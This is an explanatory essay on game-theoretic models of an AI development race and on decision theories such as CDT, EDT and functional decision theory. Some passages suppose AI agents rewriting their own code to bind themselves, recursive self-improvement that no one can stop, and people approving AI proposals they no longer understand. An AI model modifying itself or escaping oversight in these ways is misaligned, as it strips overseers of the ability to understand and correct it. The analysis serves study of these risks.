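*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead other American AI firms, soon voiced support. The forum post adds that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk from AI at 10% or more. By the post's reasoning, that level of risk makes the situation a stag hunt if they also think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

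These statements don't settle the matter, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also want everyone to slow down. The two games differ in whether a developer would hold back if it were sure that all the others would. According to Quartz, Amodei argued in another essay that the prize is so attractive that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down, which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma.

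The developers' behaviour is also hard to interpret. Conitzer cites Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, as saying that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". If he is right, they could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt.

### Unequal players

Conitzer's two players have the same options and payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which can start ahead of the other. Each state either races or pauses to maximise safety, and a state that pauses may still win. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states.

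Suppose the winner takes everything, a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good, and there is little uncertainty about who will win (0.1 on the paper's scale). Two equal states are then in a stag hunt, where each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If one state would instead win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, that leader does better to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard does better to race in either case, because racing against a leader that pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Assuring the laggard that the leader will pause therefore doesn't stop it from racing.

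### Choosing more than once

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change how fast they develop their capabilities at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capabilities and fall with its rival's.

If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, the outcome depends on the rate at which disasters would strike in a race. Suppose one unit of progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. When the disaster rate is below 0.5, both firms prefer racing to keeping pace with safety research. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria. Above 1, keeping pace is still an equilibrium,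 but permanent racing is not.

Because each firm can see the other speed up and respond, the firms can sustain pacing at every level of risk where both prefer it. Repeated choice can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where the problem is reaching the better equilibrium. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, since a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. It may also fail if capabilities are already far ahead of safety research, because the leader may then prefer to keep racing.

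The model also assumes that firms have a top speed and can stop whenever they like. If recursive self-improvement is too fast for rivals to respond, or if nobody can stop it, Conitzer's single choice is more realistic.

A choice that gives players more in every round can also leave them worse off over the whole race, because the risk of disaster accumulates. In the game studied in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Over the whole race, safe players get 59 each, while unsafe players get 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so both do better by developing safely if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also adds cumulative risks to a model of the race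 and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### Disagreement about the risk

So far, both players have agreed on r. Suppose instead that s is 1/2, but A thinks r is 3/4 and B thinks it is 3/2. A starts whatever B does. B would refrain if A did, but since A starts, B does better to start too. By B's own estimate, its payoff is then −5/4. Inspections would only confirm to B that A is going ahead. Among many developers, one that is optimistic about r could be enough to lead the rest to start.

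People are likely to disagree widely about whether to start, because they imagine very different results. At an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks some members were imagining a stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that runs factories and robots, and others one whose thinking people couldn't follow at all. He doubts that anyone yet understands the risks well enough to call recursive self-improvement safe.

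### No clear starting point

The group also had trouble saying what counts as starting. AI already speeds up the development of new AI while people do some of the steps. A later system might do everything except obtain hardware, or might only need people to approve its proposals. People might then approve steps they no longer understood, relying on the AI's argument that the steps were safe.

Conitzer accepts that treating the start as a single decision is a convenient simplification, and that what someone calls recursive self-improvement may lead nowhere. He suggests that developers could make the decision sharp by defining a red line. Both assurance and enforcement depend on such a line, because without it two developers could each promise not to start and each believe that only the other had broken the promise.

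## What self-defeat shows about a theory of rational choice

According to step 6 of the argument, if agents all lose by following a theory of rational choice, the theory is self-defeating and perhaps mistaken. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can do badly even when its only opponent is a copy of itself, and CDT may then recommend that the agent stop following CDT.

### A theory that recommends its own replacement

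Suppose someone will make an exact copy of a CDT agent tonight, and the two will play a single prisoner's dilemma tomorrow. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) show in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that CDT gives different advice before and after the copying.

Any change the agent makes to itself before it is copied will carry over to the copy. If it makes no change, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2. The rewrite causes this improvement, so CDT recommends rewriting.

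Now suppose the agent misses that chance, but each player can rewrite itself in the morning. The agent's goals are the same as the night before, but neither player can causally affect the other any more. Defecting is again the dominant strategy, so CDT recommends that each stay as it is and defect. Yet identical programs in identical situations do the same thing, so if one rewrote itself, the other would too.

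The loss can be larger with more copies. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld imagines a game played by one person and 19 copies of that person made overnight. Cooperating gives each of the other players $2,000, while defecting gives the defector $5,000. Each player gets $38,000 if all cooperate and $5,000 if all defect. If the person follows CDT and has a book on self-hypnosis, the best plan is to spend the day before the copying using it to learn to cooperate.

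### What the replacement leaves out

Oesterheld describes the general rule a CDT agent would adopt at a time t, which is to do, in any later situation, whatever it would have committed itself at t to do there. This rule takes account of copies and predictions made from the agent after t, because adopting the rule affects them, but it ignores any connection with those made from earlier versions. CDT therefore doesn't recommend becoming an agent that cooperates with all its copies.

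For example, suppose someone copies a CDT agent on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and someone copies it again on Wednesday. The agent then plays one prisoner's dilemma against each copy. It cooperates with Wednesday's copy and gets 2. It defects against Monday's copy, because nothing it did on Tuesday could have affected that copy. If Monday's copy has rewritten itself in the same way, it defects too, and the agent gets 1. The agent's total is 3. If both had taken the agent's connection to each copy into account, they would have cooperated, and the agent would have got 4.

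### Three blackmail cases

Soares and Fallenstein show that a blackmailer could exploit this gap. In their example, a researcher can predict an AI agent perfectly from its code, and has written a virus that would cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each. If the researcher releases the virus, the agent will have a day to stop it by paying $100 million. The researcher will release it only if the agent is sure to pay.

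Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing 100 million is better than losing 150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent would refuse to pay, the researcher would leave it alone and it would lose nothing. A CDT agent that sees the danger in time will therefore rewrite itself to refuse, provided the researcher will base the prediction on the new code.

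In the version that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides, but CDT now advises against it:

1. The researcher predicts the agent's behaviour from the old code, so a rewrite now has no causal effect on the prediction.
2. If the researcher predicts a refusal, there will be no virus, and the rewrite makes no difference.
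3. If the researcher predicts payment, the virus will come, and the rewrite turns a loss of 100 million into a loss of 150 million.

The agent leaves itself unchanged, the researcher works this out from the old code, and the agent loses $100 million. If it were certain that the virus was coming, it would even pay up to $50 million to avoid the rewrite. Rewriting itself before the theft wouldn't help if the researcher could still find a copy of the original code. So designers can't just build a CDT agent and leave it to find a better theory, because it would fix some of CDT's faults but have reason to keep others.

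Evidential decision theory (EDT) is open to another kind of blackmail. An agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal there, which would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher, again a perfect predictor, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a message that asks for $100 million and explains the whole procedure, but only in two situations: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.

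When an EDT agent gets the message, it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses 100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses 150 million. So it pays, even though paying can't affect whether there is a scandal.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent that would pay** | Gets the message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
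| **Agent that would refuse** | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

A CDT agent refuses. An EDT agent that considered the problem before the researcher made a prediction would bind itself to refuse as well, because doing so would cut its expected loss from 100.2 million to 0.6 million. So EDT also sometimes recommends its own replacement.

### Making oneself irrational on purpose

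Parfit denied that this sort of advice refutes a theory. He borrowed an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill the man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer influence him. The robber can't gain anything by carrying out his threats, and leaves before the police arrive.

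It was rational for the man to take the drug. But if he then begs the robber to kill the children he loves, that act is still irrational, even though his irrational state protects them. In Parfit's view, the self-interest theory can likewise imply that the driver stranded in the desert should become someone who keeps promises, if he can. Once he is home, paying the stranger will still be irrational by the same theory. These two claims are consistent because one is about changing his disposition and the other is about handing over the money.

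A defender of CDT can say the same about the agent that someone is about to copy. Fullhart explains that philosophers often answer charges of indirect self-defeat by distinguishing a theory's standard for judging acts from a procedure for making decisions. CDT could be right about which acts are rational even if an agent would do better not to use it when deciding.

Oddly, this defence implies that a designer convinced that CDT is true would have reason not to build a CDT agent. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT recommends paying the blackmailer but also recommends constructing agents that would refuse.

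### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier rejected Parfit's separation. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts it produces. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever has the highest expected utility. A *constrained maximiser* does its part in a mutually beneficial arrangement when it expects others to do theirs, even though it would gain by cheating.

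Suppose everyone can see everyone else's disposition, and the prisoner's dilemma has its usual payoffs. A constrained maximiser gets 2 when it meets another constrained maximiser and 1 otherwise, so it averages 1 + r if a fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers. Straightforward maximisers always get 1, since nobody cooperates with them.

Gauthier also considered people whose dispositions are only partly visible. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind, cooperates and gets exploited. Compared with the 1 from mutual defection, successful cooperation gains 1, being exploited loses 1 and exploiting someone gains 2. The averages are then:

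- Constrained maximiser: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q
- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2rq

The constrained maximiser does better when p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, the ratio must exceed 3. At exactly 3, with p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, both kinds average 1.2. The ratio must exceed 11 if only a tenth are constrained, and 2 even if nearly everyone is. Early adopters therefore need to be much better at recognising each other than later ones. Programs that cooperate only on proof avoid this problem because q is zero for them, so any chance of mutual recognition is enough.

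*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) examines two gaps in the argument for becoming a constrained maximiser. One is that Gauthier has each agent treat the others' dispositions as fixed while choosing its own. But the others are choosing too, and if they reason about what that agent will choose, their dispositions are no more fixed than their actions were in the original dilemma.

The other gap appears when two constrained maximisers meet. Each will cooperate if it expects the other to, and both know this. But neither has to expect the other to cooperate, so both may wait and then defect. Mintoff considers defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximisers, but this definition is circular. He also considers Richmond Campbell's suggestion to test whether a person would return cooperation if the other player moved first. But a trustworthy,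 suspicious person would pass this test and still defect when both players move at once.

Later work on program equilibrium fills this gap for programs. Two FairBots also make their cooperation conditional on each other's, and Löb's theorem shows that both cooperate. This result depends on exact rules about what counts as a proof, but Gauthier's account of human dispositions has no comparable rules.

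### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Even if it is rational to be a constrained maximiser, Gauthier still has to show that the acts this disposition leads to are rational. His critics raised the case of nuclear deterrence. A country might prevent an attack by sincerely intending to destroy any attacker. If an attack comes anyway, retaliating will kill millions and save nobody. Gauthier thought retaliation could still be rational because it came from a rational policy.

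The philosopher David Lewis replied that it can be rational to commit oneself to an irrational act. Gauthier said he couldn't understand how someone who knew that retaliation would be irrational could form the intention to retaliate. As Mintoff points out, people can expose themselves to influences that will make them irrational in the relevant way. (An agent that can rewrite its own code can do so directly.)

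Gauthier also argued that a fully rational agent assesses its policies first and lets that assessment settle what to do in each case. Gregory Kavka, another critic, agreed that policies save effort and help people coordinate. But he thought a rational agent should reconsider a policy when the stakes are high and the policy can no longer serve its purpose, as when the attack that a threat was meant to deter has already happened.

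Gauthier later moved closer to his critics' view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that an agent should go through with a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The driver should pay the stranger, because getting a lift and paying for it is better than spending the night in the desert. The country shouldn't retaliate if its threat fails, because retaliating would leave it worse off than if it had never made the threat. But if other countries know that it reasons this way, its threat won't deter them.

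### The toxin puzzle and resolute choice

Kavka's toxin puzzle involves no moves by other players, only a plan and the moment for carrying it out. A billionaire offers someone $1 million for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make the person ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A perfect mind-reading device checks the intention, and the billionaire pays in the morning. The person can keep the money without drinking the toxin. The rules forbid tricks such as hypnosis or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

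Almost anyone would accept a day of illness for $1 million. But by the afternoon the money will already have been won or lost, so there will be no reason to drink the toxin. Kavka concluded that someone who sees this can't intend to drink it, just as the driver in the desert can't decide to keep a promise he knows he will break.

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a way of choosing that would win the money. He contrasted two agents who both foresee the problem. The *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will want later and picks the best plan it expects to carry out, which here means giving up the million. The *resolute* chooser adopts the best overall plan and then carries out that plan because it has adopted it. It intends to drink, gets the million and drinks. McClennen thought resolute choice was rational because the resolute chooser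 does better by its own preferences than the sophisticated one.

A critic will say that an even better plan is to intend to drink and then not do so. McClennen can reply that nobody can form that intention while foreseeing that they won't drink. But when the afternoon comes, the agent can certainly choose not to drink, and will keep the money either way. McClennen and the critic disagree about whether having adopted a good plan is itself a reason to carry it out.

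If the rules let an agent rewrite itself at midnight, both sides would recommend that it rewrite itself to drink, and they would disagree mostly about whether to call the drinking rational. But they recommend different actions when an agent has had no chance to bind itself. A CDT agent then does what is best from that point on, while McClennen's resolute chooser follows an earlier plan only if it actually adopted one.

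### Do some situations reward irrationality?

Newcomb's problem is the best-known case in which CDT agents end up poorer. A very reliable predictor lets someone take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. People who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1 million, and those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. CDT recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the transparent box adds $1,000 whatever the closed one contains.

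Lewis accepted that people who follow CDT end up poorer, but said this was because the predictor had arranged to reward irrationality. In his view, the CDT agent made the best choice available. The closed box was already empty, so the agent could get $1,000 by taking both boxes or nothing by taking only the closed one, and it never had a chance at the million. Many philosophers find this persuasive. Oesterheld, who rejects CDT himself, cites a survey published in 2014 in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

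Parfit pointed out that if Satan ruled the universe, he could make people who believed the best theory do badly by its standards. Someone could likewise pay $1 million to every agent that follows CDT and fine all the others. Any other theory might then recommend switching to CDT. If recommending its own replacement in some possible situation were enough to refute a theory, every theory would be refuted.

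CDT's opponents can answer by comparing theories only on problems where the payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do, and not on how it reasons. Newcomb's problem is one, since the predictor fills the box for anyone who would take only that box, whatever their reason. The virus case is another, because the researcher leaves alone anyone who would refuse.

The prisoner's dilemma against a copy is harder to answer with Lewis's reply, because it involves only two agents with the same program, and nobody sets out to reward anything. A defender of CDT can say that when both cooperate, either would have got 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Opponents say this compares the actual outcome with an impossible one, because the copies can't act differently from each other. The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining another choice. CDT holds fixed everything that the choice doesn't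 cause, including what the copy does.

### Functional and updateless theories

An agent that follows functional decision theory instead imagines its decision procedure giving a different output. It asks which output would have the best results wherever the procedure runs, including in copies and in a predictor's model of the agent. It cooperates with its copy because both will produce the same output, and each gets 2 if both cooperate but only 1 if both defect. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, combines this idea with choosing a whole policy in advance. An agent that follows it can act as though it had made a good commitment even if it never had the chance to make one.

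Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that uses proofs. The agent starts with the best possible outcome and looks for a policy that provably leads to it. If it finds none, it tries the next-best outcome. In retro blackmail, the outcomes from best to worst are losing nothing, losing 100 million and losing 150 million. The agent finds no proof that paying leads to losing nothing, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. It finds a proof that refusing leads to losing nothing, because the researcher's model of it would also refuse. It therefore refuses, without having to rewrite itself first.

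In exchange, the agent must sometimes accept a sure loss. Oesterheld discusses a game in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying earns an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays when the coin lands tails, even though it knows it will get nothing back.

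The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Someone must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but visibly contains a bomb that will kill whoever takes it. Long ago, a predictor put the bomb there because it expected the person to take the right-hand box. It would not have done so if it had expected them to take the left-hand one. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box, because an agent with the policy of taking it saves $100 and almost never finds a bomb there. But this person can see the bomb and would die by taking the box. Defenders reply that an agent with that policy will almost never be in this situation. MacAskill thinks a theory of rational choice should still give the right advice when it happens.

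The theories are also unfinished. Soares and Fallenstein note that nobody has given a satisfactory rule for working out what would follow if a program produced an output that it doesn't in fact produce. If a program always outputs "Low", the statement "if this program outputs Medium, the best outcome follows" is true in ordinary logic, because its first half is false. An agent using the proof-based method may then conclude that "Medium" is the program's best option, even if "High" would lead to something better. The difficulty also affects agents that are merely similar. It is fairly clear what an agent's cooperation implies about an exact copy of it, but much less clear what it implies about a rival that uses a rough model of the agent.

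Even if such a theory could be completed, an agent using it might lose to a much simpler opponent. Suppose a person and an agent that can predict the person perfectly each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. The person writes 9, expecting the agent to predict this. The agent does, and writes 1 because anything higher would get it nothing.

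### Is collective self-defeat a defect?

The cases so far involve a single agent with reason to drop its theory, but step 6 also relies on collective self-defeat. Parfit didn't think collective self-defeat refuted the self-interest theory either, because that is a theory of individual rationality, about what would be best for each person. Each player who defects in a prisoner's dilemma has succeeded by the theory's standard.

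Parfit thought morality was different because it concerns how we should all act. Under common-sense morality, each parent has a special duty to protect their own child. In his example, each of two parents can either save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a greater one. Each does better for their own child by protecting it, whatever the other parent does. But if both do this, both children suffer the greater harm. He concluded that common-sense morality needs revising.

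In *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, Hammerton (2020) sets out Parfit's two main revisions. When following a moral rule is self-defeating, everyone should ideally do what would better achieve each person's moral aims. Each person should actually do it if enough others will for everyone's moral aims to be better achieved than if nobody did. With two parents, each should save the other's child if the other parent will do the same. This is conditional cooperation again, and each parent still needs some reason to expect the other to act.

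Hammerton also discusses a case from Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau that involves changing people's desires. Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless they get treatment. Each has a drug that will prevent one of their own killings if they take it, or two of the other's if they give it away. Suppose each has the moral aim of killing as few people as possible. Each does better by taking their own drug, whatever the other does, but then each kills two. If they treated each other, each would kill only one. So the same structure can arise when agents modify themselves for moral reasons.

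Forcehimes and Semrau treat this result as a serious objection to moral theories that give different people different aims. Hammerton replies that Parfit's revisions can be adapted to such theories. He adds that, according to several commentators, common-sense morality already contains rules that prevent these cases, so it may not need the revisions.

Fullhart defends self-defeating theories more broadly. To answer the charge that these theories contradict themselves, he distinguishes two perspectives. From the *act perspective*, an agent asks what to do given what others will or may do. From the *pattern perspective*, the agents compare whole sets of choices. "Each player should defect" and "both should cooperate rather than both defect" can both be true, because they are about different options.

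He argues that only the act perspective can guide a choice, since it uses information that the pattern perspective leaves out. In one of his examples, a dictatorship controls 100,000 people with electronic bracelets that suddenly stop working. The regime will fall if everyone removes their bracelet and revolts, but if anyone holds back, those who acted will be tortured and executed. The best pattern is for everyone to revolt. But each person knows that someone among the 100,000 will lose their nerve, so each should keep the bracelet on.

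Fullhart applies this reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma on the ground that the players act independently. That is reasonable for two strangers, but two exact copies can't make different choices. Someone who installs the same decision theory in many agents, unlike a single player, is choosing a pattern of choices, so how the agents do when they all follow the theory is relevant. A developer can therefore have good reason to avoid a collectively self-defeating theory even if each agent that follows it makes no mistake.

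Fullhart also doubts that Parfit's view of morality settles what a person should do all things considered. Even if morality has to be a code that works for everyone, it doesn't follow that every theory of what to do must be one. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, rejects Parfit's condition even for morality, arguing that morality and every other interesting kind of normative standard are sometimes directly collectively self-defeating. If he is right, nobody can reject a theory just because it is sometimes self-defeating in this way. It would still matter how often this happens and how much the theory's followers lose.

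### Perhaps no simple theory does well

Kokotajlo draws a more sceptical conclusion from commitment races. He suggests that there may be no simple algorithm like CDT, EDT or updateless decision theory that does well among many different agents that learn about each other and modify themselves over a long period. He thinks the best 10% of people might do better there than the best simple algorithm, and perhaps even the best 90% would. He still hopes that a good simple algorithm exists.

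He proposes looking at more complicated ways of deciding. One is to imagine a wise and capable person, remove their remaining faults, and give them a safe place to think and any tools they want. This person could work out what each decision theory recommends and decide when to follow it. Another is to maximise expected utility but refuse any option that the agent classifies as letting someone exploit it. A clever opponent might exploit the agent in ways it fails to recognise, so the agent may need to revise its classifier as it learns.

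In the same discussion, another participant objected that potential exploiters could adopt equally rigid rules against compromise. The agent would then avoid exploitation but end up in damaging conflicts, and Kokotajlo agreed that this could happen. He was more hopeful about agents that find a good way to bargain before they think about their rivals. Such agents could learn from history, since human societies have developed ideas of fairness that let people with different aims deal with each other without rewarding bullies. But an AI that learns from people may also learn their weaknesses, such as their tendency to give in to threats.
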